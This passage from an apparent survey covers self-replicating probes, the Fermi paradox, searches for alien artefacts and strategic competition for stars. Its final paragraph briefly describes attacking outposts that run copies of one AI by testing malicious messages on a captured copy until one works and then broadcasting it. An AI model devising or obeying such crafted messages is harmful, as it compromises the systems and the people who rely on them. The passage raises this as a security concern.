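Building usually takes longer than flying, so faster craft don't help much. Making them five times faster saves less than a million years, while doubling the length of each hop saves 2.5 million because it halves the number of stops. The row with 1,000 years of building matches Freitas's plan, in which a seed needs that long to produce its first starship.

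Settlement would spread more slowly than the ships fly, because real routes would zigzag and the stars near some outposts would already be settled. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1978 simulation by Eric Jones in which the frontier of settlement moved at 6 per cent of the ships' speed. At that rate, ships flying at a tenth of light speed would take 17 million years to settle the galaxy from end to end. Even the slowest crossing in the table takes about half a per cent of the galaxy's age.

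### Exploring without copying

The crossing is quick because every outpost sends out craft of its own. Bjørk (2007), in *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes*, simulated a search by craft that can't copy themselves. Each large probe flies to a distant star at a tenth of light speed and releases eight smaller ones. These fly past the 40,000 nearest stars, then return to the large probe, which moves on. Eight large probes took 292 million years to cover about 4 per cent of the stars that might support life. 200 large probes took 15 million years to cover the same share.

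Bjørk concluded that aliens may not have contacted us because they haven't had time to find us, but his figures don't really support this. At the pace of the 200 probes, covering all the suitable stars would take about 400 million years, or 4 per cent of the galaxy's age. A more serious problem, which he acknowledges, is that he assumes no probe ever breaks down.

Cotta and Morales (2009), in *A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes*, kept the same basic design but planned better routes, which saved about 10 per cent of the time. They then asked how many civilisations could be exploring like this without our knowing, which depends on how long the evidence of a visit lasts. If probes last 50 million years and the evidence lasts one million, we would probably have noticed if more than 100 to 1,000 civilisations were exploring in any given million years. If the evidence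 lasts 100 million years, that limit falls to about ten. We could therefore learn more from a single lasting marker in the solar system than from a long series of visits that left nothing behind.

Craft can also gain speed using almost no fuel by swinging past a moving star, as the Voyager probes did with planets. *The Effect of Probe Dynamics on Galactic Exploration Timescales* (2012) simulated a single probe and found that these slingshots let it explore about 100 times faster. Nicholson and Forgan repeated the experiment with self-replicating probes in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013). Their probes could reach only about 9 kilometres per second under their own power, roughly half the speed of Voyager 1. Self-replication helped more than slingshots did, shortening the exploration by a factor of up to 1,000. However, the simulation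 held the stars still, while real stars drift past one another about three times faster than these craft fly.

### Whether the front could stall

Settlement may have spread across the galaxy and missed us. Geoffrey Landis suggested this in 1998, using percolation theory, the mathematics of how liquid seeps through porous rock. In his model, craft have a limited range, and each new settlement either sends out more craft or sends none. If too few settlements send craft, the expansion dies out. On a grid where every star has six neighbours, the expansion can continue indefinitely once about 31 per cent of settlements send craft. Just above that threshold, it leaves large empty regions behind the settlements that send none, and the Sun could be in one of those regions.

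Landis assumed that stars don't move. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues included stellar motion in their simulations of 10,000 systems at a time, and allowed for only some systems being suitable for settlement. When the stars are motionless, the settlement front advances freely only if stars have, on average, about four suitable systems within range. Near the Sun, a craft with a range of 10 light-years can reach about ten systems, so at least 38 per cent would have to be suitable.

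Because stars move, the settlement front can't stall for long. Stars near the Sun drift at about 30 kilometres per second, which keeps bringing new systems within range, and the fastest stars carry their settlements along at about 100 kilometres per second. That motion alone would spread settlements across the galaxy in about 300 million years, however poor the craft. There has also been time to fill in the systems behind the front, even if each doubling took 200 million years, because going from one settled system to 100 billion takes about 37 doublings.

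This rules out gaps that the front never reached, but gaps could still open later as settlements die. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues derive a simple formula for the share of suitable systems that are settled once births and deaths balance:

X = 1 − T_l / T_s

T_l is the average time between launches from a settlement, and T_s is how long a settlement keeps launching. If settlements launch once every 100,000 years and last 125,000, only 20 per cent of suitable systems are occupied at any time. If they die out before their first launch, the formula gives zero occupied systems. In the simulations, though, small clusters of neighbouring systems sometimes survived by resettling one another. In one such run, a given system had an 89 per cent chance of going unsettled for at least a million years.

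This explains the absence of biological settlers well, since they need particular kinds of planet and may wait a very long time for one to come within range, but it works less well for machines. An outpost needs rock, metal and power, which most systems probably have, so its next target is usually already in range and the time between launches is just the building time. If building takes 500 years, nine in ten systems would stay empty only if outposts lasted no more than about 560 years on average. Machines that could survive a century in flight and then build an industry would have to fail, or lose interest, soon after launching their first craft.

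### The argument from absence

If crossing the galaxy takes so little time, the fact that nobody has seen a probe may be evidence about who else exists. Michael Hart made this argument about living settlers in 1975, and Tipler applied it to self-replicating probes in 1980. Tipler's version runs roughly like this:

1. If other civilisations able to build self-replicating probes had arisen in the galaxy, at least one would have launched some long ago.
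2. Those probes, or their descendants, would have reached the solar system by now.
3. If they had, people would have noticed them.
4. Nobody has noticed any.

Therefore, no such civilisation has arisen in the galaxy. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first three premises are assumptions, as Freitas pointed out in 1985.

Sagan and Newman disputed the first two. They answered the second by arguing that a long-lived civilisation must keep its population nearly constant, and that only crowded worlds send out ships. They calculated that a civilisation with no population growth would need 13 billion years to reach Earth. They also thought no civilisation would keep settling new worlds for more than about three million years.

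Later writers have mostly rejected this part of the reply. Crowding is a poor reason to send ships, because they can't carry away enough people to relieve an overcrowded planet, and it doesn't motivate a machine that builds a probe because it is programmed to. The reply also works only if the three-million-year limit applies to every settlement of every civilisation. In 2014 Jason Wright and colleagues named this kind of assumption the "monocultural fallacy".

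Sagan and Newman objected to the first premise, arguing that self-replicating probes are too dangerous to build. They calculated that unchecked copying would convert the galaxy into about 10⁴⁷ probes within 150 generations. Ellery answers that designers could limit the number of generations. But crossing the galaxy in hops of 10 light-years takes 10,000 generations, and a limit of 150 would stop the probes after 1,500 light-years. A civilisation cautious enough to set a low limit would therefore leave most of the galaxy empty, much as Sagan and Newman expected. The argument from absence requires only one reckless civilisation, so this objection is strongest if there have been few civilisations.

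They also suggested that aliens might have deliberately bypassed the solar system because intelligent life was evolving here, or that some might have built machines that hunt self-replicating probes. The first would require civilisations thousands of light-years apart to agree on a policy and keep to it. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, cites work by Duncan Forgan that casts doubt on the second, since hunters generally don't reduce the number of probes by much. In nature, too, predators rarely eat all their prey, because they starve when prey become scarce.

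The first premise depends on how many civilisations there have been and how much they differ. The second has held up well, at least for durable machines. The third depends on how thoroughly anyone has looked.

### Kipping's version for the whole universe

If probes can cross a galaxy, they may be able to reach other galaxies as well, and then the question is why none have arrived from anywhere. Kipping calculates the share of galaxies, f, that self-spreading technology would have taken over by time t:

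f = 1 − exp[ −λ(t − t₀) − (4π/3) λ n u³ ∫ R(t′)³ dt′ ]

Here λ is the rate at which such technology arises in each galaxy, t₀ is the earliest time it can arise, n is the number of galaxies per unit volume, and u is the speed of the front. The integral runs from t₀ to t. R(t′) allows for the expansion of the universe, so u × R(t′) is the distance a front starting at time t′ has travelled by time t, measured on a map that expands with space.

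The first term in the brackets covers technology that arises in the galaxy itself, and the second covers fronts arriving from elsewhere. The second is far larger because each front sweeps over many galaxies. Kipping assumes that galaxies are spread evenly, that the rate λ stays constant after t₀, that a front never slows or stops, and that it takes over each galaxy immediately and permanently.

| Speed of the front | Earliest start (billion years after the Big Bang) | Share of galaxies that must start a front for half to be taken over by today |
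|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 7.3 | 1 in 240,000 |
| 10% of light speed | 4.5 | 1 in 1 million |
| Close to light speed | 4.5 | 1 in 1 billion |

The start at 4.5 billion years allows only as much time as Earth took to produce a technological species. The later start adds 2.8 billion years for the first rocky planets to form. Raising λ tenfold increases the share of galaxies taken over from half to 99.9 per cent, so only a narrow range of rates would leave the universe partly full.

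Kipping explains why the absence of a front here doesn't by itself show that such technology almost never arises. If fronts leave no room for new civilisations, any new civilisation will find itself in a region that no front has reached, even if such regions are extremely rare. We can therefore infer little from our own existence about how full the rest of the universe is. Another way of reasoning gives more weight to universes that contain more observers like us. Such observers would be few if λ were very low, because civilisations would hardly ever arise, and few if it were very high, because fronts would leave them no room. This approach most favours a universe that is about 63 per cent full. Philosophers haven't agreed which way of reasoning is right.

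The engineering assumption is also demanding. At the density of galaxies Kipping uses, neighbouring galaxies are typically about 15 million light-years apart, so a craft flying at a tenth of light speed would still have to work after 150 million years in space. Kipping supports that speed by citing Breakthrough Starshot, but that plan's tiny craft would have to last only about twenty years and couldn't stop. The calculation is best read as showing what follows if reliable intergalactic probes are possible.

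### Grabby civilisations and our early date

Robin Hanson, the economist who wrote about uploads, starts instead from the observation that humanity seems to have arrived early. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), he and his colleagues divide aliens into loud and quiet. Loud aliens expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy, while quiet ones fail to do at least one of these. They model the loud ones as "grabby" civilisations, which prevent new civilisations from arising in the space they take.

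The claim that we are early rests on the idea of hard steps, evolutionary advances so unlikely that most planets never complete them. If life must complete n hard steps in sequence, the chance that a planet has completed them grows as the nth power of time. With three steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a thousand times the chance. Small stars can shine for trillions of years, so nearly all civilisations should appear on their planets in the far future. We appeared when the universe was only 13.8 billion years old.

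If grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, no one can arise in the far future, so it is no longer surprising that we appeared this early. The model has three parameters: the number of hard steps, the rate at which grabby civilisations appear, and the speed at which they expand. Hanson and colleagues estimate that such civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

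Expansion from star to star can explain why we see no outposts, provided the settlement front moves at a large fraction of light speed. A front that set out from a billion light-years away at half of light speed would arrive a billion years after its first light, leaving plenty of time for someone here to notice it. At 99 per cent of light speed, the gap would be only about ten million years. Most observers at any given moment would therefore see no sign of an approaching front.

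If grabby civilisations develop from quiet ones, the model also implies that quiet ones can be common only if very few of them turn grabby. We could expect even one other quiet civilisation to have ever been active in our galaxy only if the chance of a quiet civilisation turning grabby were as low as about 1 in 10,000.

All of this depends on our being early. In 2025 Daniel Mills and colleagues challenged the hard-steps idea, arguing that complex life may have appeared when Earth's environment allowed it rather than through a series of lucky accidents. Planets of small stars may also be poor places for life, since these stars flare violently when young. If long-lived planets don't produce civilisations, the time at which we appeared needs no special explanation. Hanson and colleagues accept that we would not be implausibly early if there were fewer than two hard steps and planets stayed habitable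 for only a limited time.

Their estimate that the universe is about half full is close to the 63 per cent that Kipping derives from one kind of reasoning about observers. But the agreement is weak support for either figure, because both are inferred from facts about ourselves, without any observation of distant expanders.

### Quiet expansion

Ivliev questions whether expanding civilisations would be visible. In his scenario, a civilisation launches one 10-kilogram probe a year at 1 per cent of light speed. After 10,000 years it has sent one to each of the roughly 10,000 systems within 100 light-years. If each successful probe builds two or three more from local material, there are between a million and a billion sites within a few million years. The sites use little power, stay dormant for long periods, seldom transmit and keep away from living planets.

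Ivliev concludes from this that no old, stable civilisation in our part of the galaxy ever became able to run such a programme, because at least one would have done so and its probes should be here. Ivliev also concludes that any successful expansion elsewhere would probably be quiet, so we can infer little from the lack of visible empires.

The harder quiet probes are to see, the less our failure to see them shows that they aren't here. Ivliev admits that a quiet expansion may be hard to tell from no expansion, but still prefers the view that nobody came, because it doesn't require aliens everywhere to be restrained or secretive. The argument for quietness depends on expanders mainly wanting backups and knowledge. An expander that wanted as much energy as possible would have reason to build a Dyson swarm, and competition may favour settlers that grow fast.

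Astronomers can look for that kind of expansion. A Dyson swarm has to get rid of the energy it collects, so it would glow in the infrared. In a survey called G-HAT, astronomers used data from NASA's WISE telescope to look for this glow in about 100,000 galaxies, and found no obvious case of a galaxy with most of its starlight turned into waste heat. This is good evidence that galaxy-wide energy collection is rare, but the survey could not have detected a few thousand dormant probes.

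### Testing a hypothesis that predicts faint traces

A prediction of faint traces is testable if it specifies their number, size and location. Ivliev's figures provide some of this detail. A civilisation that sent a probe to every system within 100 light-years would have sent one here if the Sun was within that range. He suggests looking on the Moon, on asteroids and in stable orbits.

But finding nothing would at first be only weak evidence that nothing had come. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a quiet expansion reached the solar system. If it did, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that it left something visible on the Moon's surface, and that a search would find 90 per cent of such objects. Finding nothing would lower the probability that the expansion arrived only from 50 to 45 per cent. Lowering it much further would take many searches in different kinds of place, although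 one confirmed artefact would be enough to show that the expansion had arrived.

Another problem with Ivliev's combined hypothesis is that he can fit either search result to it. Finding a small probe would support quiet expansion, and he says that finding none in a highly sensitive search would support the view that civilisations rarely get that far. The two claims therefore need separate tests. A dormant alien probe on the Moon would refute the claim that nobody came, while a galaxy full of Dyson swarms would count heavily against the claim that successful expanders stay quiet.

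### Traces that machines might have left here

Ellery proposes more specific traces, based on how a self-replicating probe would have to work. He expects it to build a factory on the Moon and run nuclear reactors on lunar thorium. Neutrons turn thorium-232 into uranium-233, which splits into products that include neodymium-144 and barium-137. An unusual ratio of thorium to either of these products could reveal an ancient reactor. Scientists discovered an ancient reactor on Earth in a similar way. In 1972, they found that uranium from Oklo in Gabon contained too little uranium-235, and traced the shortage to a natural reactor that had run about 1.8 billion years earlier.

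Mining for fuel would be hard to detect because it would use so little of the supply. Ellery imagines 1.5 million factories that together draw 3 terawatts and use almost 4,000 tonnes of thorium a year. After a thousand years, they would have used less than one part in two million of the thorium in the Moon's crust. That change would be far too small to notice, so searchers would probably have to find the waste itself. Mining helium-3 from Jupiter's atmosphere to fuel the next starship would be even harder to trace. Taking enough for a craft that could stop at its destination would reduce the planet's supply by about one part in a trillion.

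Asteroid mines would also be hard to recognise. An efficient factory would recycle its chemicals and old machines. Many of its leftovers, such as clays, occur naturally on asteroids, and a mined asteroid might look much like one that a collision had broken up. Ellery notes that porcelain would be an exception, because it doesn't occur naturally.

His most speculative idea is that a visiting probe might have buried a gift among the Moon's useful ores in return for what it took. Only a species advanced enough to mine there would find it, and he suggests that a suitable gift would be a machine able to build almost anything. The idea relies on a guess about how aliens would behave, but people already mining the Moon could check it with little extra effort.

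### How little anyone has searched

NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed the Moon in enough detail to show the Apollo landers and other objects down to about half a metre across. Ellery considers this enough to rule out artefacts on the surface. Vidal, Fields and colleagues, including Ellery, say in their review *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) that nobody has yet searched the images systematically. The review is more convincing, because the photographs can't rule out artefacts until they have been examined. In trials, software has picked out the Apollo 15 lander as unusual, so a complete search looks feasible.

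The rest of the solar system is less well covered. Vidal and colleagues put the resolution of maps at about 250 metres for Mercury and 10 kilometres for the moons of Uranus. The best images of Jupiter's moon Europa show details 6 metres across, but only in narrow strips. Spacecraft have flown close to about a dozen of the more than one million known asteroids in the main belt. Earth is easy to reach but a poor place to look, because erosion and the movement of the crust would probably have destroyed any artefact older than about four million years.

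Astronomers can also search older records, though the results can be hard to interpret. Beatriz Villarroel and colleagues found nine points of light on a Palomar Observatory photographic plate from 12 April 1950 that were missing from another plate taken within half an hour. The first human-made satellite was launched seven years later. The group later reported that such flashes were rarer in Earth's shadow, as expected if they were sunlight reflecting off shiny objects in orbit. Other researchers have argued that the points are flaws in the photographic coating, and Watters and colleagues disputed the shadow evidence in a 2026 reanalysis.

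Vidal and colleagues call the argument of Hart and Tipler flawed because people have barely begun to look. They are right about small or dormant probes. Ivliev's 10-kilogram probe, if it were as dense as water, would be a ball 27 centimetres across, too small to show up even in the best pictures of the Moon. Their objection is weaker for probes that copy themselves as fast as they can. A 100-ton factory that doubled its mass every ten years would outweigh the asteroid belt in about 550 years, if it had enough power and never ran short of a vital part. The asteroids are still there, so no such factory has run unchecked in the solar system.

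## Competing for stars

If no alien machines are mining the asteroids, an expedition's first rivals will probably come from its own home system. Two governments, companies or AIs might want the same star, and each would have to decide whether to hurry. Nobody has raced for a star or fought over one, so the evidence consists of physics, game theory and informed guesses. People who agree about the physics still disagree about how a race would go.

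### When being first matters

The advantage of arriving first depends on how fast an outpost grows. Suppose a second expedition lands ten years after the first, with an identical seed. If factories double every year, the first outpost will be about a thousand times larger and can decide what happens to the newcomer. If they double every 52 years, as in Freitas's plan, it will be only 14 per cent larger, and the two would have to share the system or fight on nearly equal terms.

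Legal claims offer little protection. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids governments from claiming territory in space, while a 2015 US law lets American companies own what they mine there. Both would be hard to enforce ten light-years from the nearest court.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, gives settlers a cruder kind of property right. He assumes that nobody would invade a settled system, because a civilisation able to turn matter into energy could destroy its resources rather than surrender them. The invader would have used resources on the attack and gained nothing. This threat deters only invaders who want the system's resources, not those who want to eliminate a rival. It is also hard to believe if the invader demands only a tenth of the system, since the defender would lose less by handing over that share than by destroying everything.

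### Earth, the Sun and the galaxy

Jordan Stone, who writes about the governance of space, divides the competition for humanity's long-term future into three stages. In the first, one actor might take control of Earth with the most powerful AI or with machines that copy themselves. If nobody does, one actor might come to dominate the solar system by building a Dyson swarm. If nobody does that either, the competition moves out to the galaxy. Stone guesses that the first stage determines about 70 per cent of the long-term future, the second about 30 per cent and the third almost nothing, because by then too many strong actors would be competing for any of them to win.

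Stone thinks an actor who wants the galaxy should start with the Sun. In an illustrative case, one side launches straight for a star 10 light-years away at a tenth of light speed and arrives in year 100. The other spends 30 years building part of a swarm, uses the swarm's power to launch at half of light speed, and arrives in year 50. At these speeds, building the swarm first is faster as long as it takes less than 80 years. The swarm's owner could also block the laser that was pushing or braking the first side's craft.

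Stone also expects a small lead in building the swarm to become overwhelming. In the model, the leader's collectors cover about 80 times their original area after four years, so a rival starting then would have to invest $40 billion to match it, 80 times the leader's original $500 million. Towards the end of a 36-year build, the leader has about five times its rival's energy. It could use that energy to attack, or put new collectors closer to the Sun, where they would shade the rival's.

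When two sides grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant. If both double their industry every year, a side with a one-year lead has twice as much as its rival after five years and after twenty. The ratio falls once the leader runs short of sunlight or metal. It rises only if a bigger industry grows faster, or if the leader hinders its rival. A leader therefore has to use its advantage before the space around the Sun fills up.

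One reader of Stone's argument asked why a swarm should take at least 20 years. Stone replied that the range of 20 to 60 years came from an unpublished reworking of Armstrong and Sandberg's model and was a personal judgement. The same reader calculated that a million-ton industry that doubled every month could grow to the mass of Mercury in about four years. The reader argued that everyone with such machines would see that waiting a year was ruinous, so nobody would wait and the gaps between rivals would be short.

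That is a good reason to expect short gaps, but short gaps would matter more. If industry doubles every month, a one-year lead means 4,096 times as much industry, and even a three-month lead means eight times as much.

Another reader thought there was so much room for growth on Earth that one actor might gain a decisive lead before going to space. Stone gives about a 20 per cent chance that someone could build a swarm in secret by passing the work off as asteroid mining. A third reader doubted this, comparing today's separate, poorly funded projects to a medieval blacksmith and the necessary industry to a gigafactory. A programme big enough to close that gap quickly would be hard to hide. The objection is convincing for the next few decades, but less so if asteroid mining has already become a large business.

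### What extra speed costs and buys

A side that wants to reach the stars first can trade matter for speed. Sandberg supposes that a mature civilisation could turn matter entirely into energy, which is far beyond any present technology. If it makes a fraction f of its matter into probes and uses the rest to launch them, they reach a speed of

v = c√(1 − f²)

Putting more of the matter into probes produces more of them, but they travel more slowly. If half the matter goes into probes, they reach 87 per cent of light speed, and if a tenth does, they reach 99.5 per cent.

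The table uses the exact formula for kinetic energy, (γ − 1)mc², where γ is the Lorentz factor. It gives each energy as the mass that a civilisation would have to convert into energy. The third column assumes that each craft carries the fuel a perfect rocket would need to stop it.

| Speed (% of light speed) | Matter converted per kg of craft (kg) | Matter converted per kg of payload, with braking fuel aboard (kg) | Years behind a light signal after 1,000 light-years | Share of the reachable universe within range |
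|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 1,000 | 13% |
| 80 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 250 | 51% |
| 90 | 1.3 | 5.6 | 111 | 73% |
| 99 | 6.1 | 86 | 10 | 97% |
| 99.9 | 21 | 960 | 1 | 99.7% |
| 99.99 | 70 | 9,900 | 0.1 | 99.97% |

Going from 90 to 99 per cent of light speed takes about 15 times as much energy per kilogram of payload and gets the craft there a century sooner. Going from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent takes ten times as much energy and saves 11 months. The last column uses the rough rule that range grows in proportion to speed. It matters only for flights between galaxies, and even there the final step gains less than 0.3 per cent.

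Dust limits how fast a craft can travel, however much energy is available to accelerate it. Sandberg sets an upper bound on that speed by assuming that a craft can't survive hitting a grain with enough energy to break every chemical bond in the craft. For a craft made of diamond, that is about 66 million joules per kilogram. By this measure, a one-kilogram craft that might hit a grain of 2.5 millionths of a gram has to stay below 63 per cent of light speed, but a one-ton craft could exceed 99.999 per cent. A real craft would fail well below these speeds, since an impact does most of its damage in one place.

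Thin gas is also a problem, because at these speeds it hits the craft like a beam from a particle accelerator. Sandberg calculates that a cube a metre across would heat to the melting point of iron at about 99.7 per cent of light speed. A long, thin craft could go faster, though he expects radiation damage to become a problem at Lorentz factors of only a few, or roughly 95 per cent of light speed. If so, the speeds in the last two rows of the table may be unattainable, whatever resources are available.

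### The richer side and the patient side

Below these limits, the side with more resources wins if each side can see the other's plans. It sends probes of the same mass to the same stars and uses its extra energy to fly them faster. The weaker side could concentrate on a few stars and send faster probes to those, but the stronger side would see this and do the same. So the weaker side needs secrecy, or at least unpredictable choices of target.

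Once both sides' craft fly as fast as dust allows, extra energy can't make them any faster. Each side can instead send more probes and hope that one gets lucky. Sandberg compares these probes to lottery tickets and notes that a side might launch them even if most would fail.

Waiting also favours the richer side. Over a billion light-years, a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay, so rivals heading for distant galaxies should wait until their technology stops improving. By then the richer side can get everywhere first, which gives the weaker side a reason to launch early and in secret.

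A more promising plan for the weaker side is to settle nearby stars first. In Sandberg's example, two groups race to a target 200 light-years away. Group 1 has 80 per cent of a solar system's resources, flies at 83 per cent of light speed and arrives after 240 years. Group 2 has the other 20 per cent and, flying directly at 55 per cent of light speed, would need 361 years. If it first spreads through the nearest stars and gathers their resources, it can reach the target after 214 years. It must gather for at least 7 years to win, but more than 40 gives Group 1 too long a start.

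Two assumptions help Group 2 a great deal. First, the speeds in the example imply a fleet that weighs as much as the whole solar system. With a much smaller fleet, a fifth of the solar system would be enough to reach nearly maximal speed, and gathering more would help little. Second, the calculation assumes that Group 2 can use new resources as soon as it reaches them, although Armstrong and Sandberg had allowed about 40 years for turning a planet into launch energy. With those 40 years added, Group 2 loses in the example, and it would win only if the target were more than about 275 light-years away.

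The strategy is therefore sound for long races between very large fleets. Group 1 could also copy it, and Sandberg considers it a major strategic mistake for Group 1 not to claim the nearby stars first.

A civilisation competing with aliens for stars has to decide how far away to send its probes. If civilisations arise at random places and times, nearby systems are probably unclaimed but few, and very distant ones will probably be claimed by the time a probe arrives. Sandberg therefore recommends concentrating on distances comparable to the typical spacing between civilisations. Nobody knows that spacing, so he would spread the probes over a wide range of distances.

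### One Sun divided among ten billion stars

Sandberg also works out how much probe one solar system could send to every star in the galaxy. He counts 10¹⁰ stars and uses a Lorentz factor of 3.7, or 96 per cent of light speed. At that speed each kilogram of probe uses up 3.7 kilograms of matter, one for the probe itself and 2.7 for its kinetic energy. The Sun's mass is 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, so each star's share is

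2 × 10³⁰ ÷ (3.7 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 5.4 × 10¹⁹ kg

This is about a fifth of the mass of Vesta, one of the largest asteroids, for every star. Most astronomers count at least ten times as many stars, which would cut the share to a fiftieth of Vesta. Spread over the 10²² stars of the reachable universe, the same budget gives 54,000 tons each. (Sandberg's paper has a tenth of that, apparently through a slip.)

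Expeditions need far less than the galactic figure. Hein and Baxter's 260-ton payload would weigh about 1,900 tons with the fuel a perfect rocket would need to stop it. Sending a hundred of these to each of the ten billion stars would use about four trillionths of the Sun's mass. The energy needed, including the energy to make antimatter for braking, equals about 50 years of sunlight.

All of this assumes perfect efficiency. If the machinery wasted 99.9 per cent of the energy, the launches would still use only a few billionths of the Sun's mass-energy, but collecting that energy as sunlight would take 50,000 years. A side in a hurry is likely to run short of power long before it runs short of matter.

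### The settlers that a frontier selects

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) reaches a gloomier conclusion by asking what sort of settler will be at the very front after many generations of settlement. He assumes that settlers differ, that their descendants resemble them, and that whoever lands first at an empty star keeps it.

Let R be the resources an outpost has gathered when it launches, C the cost of each craft, and A the number it has to launch for one to survive the trip. The average number of new outposts it founds is then

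G = R ÷ (C × A)

Hanson shows that G must equal 1 at the leading edge. If settlers there could found two new outposts each, some could launch a little earlier or fly a little faster, accept heavier losses, and still keep up their numbers. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. This continues until nobody has any surplus left to trade for speed. If one craft in a thousand survives, for example, each outpost uses everything it can quickly gather to build the thousand craft needed to found one successor.

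Competition at the front therefore favors settlers who grow fast, accept huge losses and devote almost no resources to anything else. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, compares their lives to those of wild animals and subsistence farmers, but adds that the settlers may still find their lives worthwhile. Settlers who fall slightly behind take even greater risks, because only an unlikely success can get them back to the front.

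They also leave a lot behind. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. A settler in a hurry has no use for anything that takes too long to exploit, including most of a star's light, which comes out over billions of years. In the later essay he adds that a few settlers who stayed put could develop a region and hold it indefinitely. Competition at the front selects only weakly against leaving such settlers behind, so their aims might have little to do with speed. On this account, the regions behind a ruthless frontier could still be varied and prosperous.

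The waste depends on four assumptions. Technology must stop improving, or home could send better craft to overtake the rebels. The front must be beyond any central authority's control. Crossing the galaxy must take many hops, because selection needs many generations. If a craft can fly directly to any star, as in Sandberg's budget, hardly any selection takes place. Finally, extra resources must keep adding speed or range. Hanson gives at least a 5 per cent chance that these assumptions fit at least 5 per cent of humanity's descendants.

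### Whether racing would burn the galaxy

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects a race for the stars to waste little. He thinks, though he says he hasn't looked into it seriously, that a small fraction of resources is enough to send an enormous number of probes at nearly maximal speed, and that using more would achieve almost nothing. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI, answered that kinetic energy rises without limit as speed approaches that of light, and that a side wanting to beat a rival always has to go faster than the rival does.

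The table of speeds supports Greenblatt on this point. As ships approach the speed of light, the energy needed rises without limit, but the time saved by going faster shrinks towards zero, and dust may end the contest early.

Dai's second argument is harder to dismiss. A side that can't go faster can send more craft, including warships to fight over each star. He illustrates this with a simple game. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second galaxy of equal size. If A spends a and B spends b, A ends up with

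(0.5 − a) + a ÷ (a + b)

where the last term is A's share of the second galaxy. Each player does best, given what the other does, by spending 0.25. Both burn half of what they own, split the new galaxy evenly, and finish with 0.75 each. If they had agreed to split it without spending anything, they would have had 1 each.

The result comes from assuming that shares depend only on the ratio of spending, however much both sides have already spent. That may be right for spending on warships but is probably wrong for spending on speed. The fraction of resources lost also depends on the size of the new territory. If it were twice as large as everything the players owned, they would use up all they had, a third of the combined total. If it were ten billion times as large, they would still use up all they had, but that would be only one part in ten billion of the total.

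So a single contest for the whole galaxy, fought from one solar system, can't waste much of it, but settlers could waste a large share if they compete again in each new system for the next one. Dai thinks they are likely to do so if direct flights have a limited range and settlers can convert a star's mass to energy quickly, perhaps with small black holes. Both conditions depend on future engineering, and nobody can yet say with much confidence whether they will hold.

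Toby Ord, who estimated the size of the reachable universe, used to think Hanson was probably right that uncoordinated settlement would waste most of the galaxy's resources, but now puts the chance at about 30 per cent. He points out that Hanson never estimated what share would be lost, and that it could be less than a millionth. That is plausible, since racers who used all of the Sun's light for a million years would consume about one part in 15 million of its mass-energy. Ord also expects craft to reach any star in the galaxy in one or two hops, though he considers flights between galaxies more of a problem. He says neither side has a strong argument yet.

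Even a race that uses few resources could go badly if the winners want only to keep expanding. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such value systems "locust-like". Someone who hopes to fill a galaxy with happy lives could copy most of a ruthless rival's strategy and behave differently only after winning. But if the rival burns a whole star to arrive slightly earlier, copying it would destroy what they came for. How serious this problem is again depends on whether burning the star would give a useful lead.

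### Attack and defence between stars

Racing matters less if a late arrival can take a star by force. Most writers on the subject expect defence dominance, meaning that holding a star system takes far fewer resources than conquering it. One argument is that attackers need much more energy to deliver material. Sending one kilogram to another star at half of light speed and stopping it there takes at least 2.4 × 10¹⁶ joules, even with a perfect rocket. A defender can launch a kilogram of local rock at 30 kilometres per second with 450 million joules, about 50 million times less. The defender also has a star for power and factories nearby.

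An invader can get around some of this by bringing only a seed. If the seed lands unnoticed on a remote comet, it can grow from local material as the first settlers did. The Sun may have a trillion comets, and watching them all would be hard even for a mature outpost.

Distance gives warning of slow attacks but not fast ones. In the table, the defender either sees the launch from 10 light-years away or detects the projectile as it passes a sensor 1,000 times as far from the star as Earth is from the Sun.

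| Speed of the attack (% of light speed) | Warning if the launch is visible | Warning from the distant sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 years | 52 days |
| 50 | 10 years | 6 days |
| 90 | 13 months | 15 hours |
| 99 | 37 days | 84 minutes |
| 100 (a laser) | None | None |

Stone proposes surrounding a system with a field of debris that would absorb the first shots and give early warning. The debris would help against projectiles, but it couldn't give advance warning of a laser, because the flash from the debris would arrive together with the beam.

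A laser could also do enormous damage. An infrared laser with an emitter 1,000 kilometres across could focus its beam on a spot about 230 kilometres wide at a distance of 10 light-years. If it used a thousandth of the Sun's output, the light would be several billion times as intense as sunlight on Earth. A planet couldn't dodge that beam, but a small collector in a Dyson swarm could. The attacker would see the collector as it was 10 years earlier, and the beam would take another 10 years to arrive. Over those 20 years, a collector that had changed its speed by one metre per second would have moved about 600,000 kilometres from where the attacker expected it. Large, efficient structures that can't move quickly would be much easier targets, so safety might require a less efficient design.

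Capturing a system is a different problem from destroying it. Hanson thinks long-distance weapons might be practical, but expects them to ruin a system rather than capture it. An attacker who wants the star would also have to send settlers, who would arrive years after the weapons and might find survivors rebuilding. The attacker wouldn't know whether the strike had worked until light from the system reached it. Stone estimates that a defender could hold off an attacker's whole swarm with about a fifth of its own, and thinks a twentieth might be enough. These figures are personal judgements and aren't based on a model of a battle.

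Malicious messages are an easier weapon to use, because they travel at light speed and need no supplies. Outposts that receive new minds from home are especially exposed. If a thousand outposts run the same AI, an attacker that obtains one copy could test messages on it until one works, then send it to all of them. An outpost can protect itself by refusing to run anything it receives, but it would also lose software updates and any travellers who come by signal. Nobody can calculate the odds that such an attack would succeed, because they depend on how secure future minds can be made.

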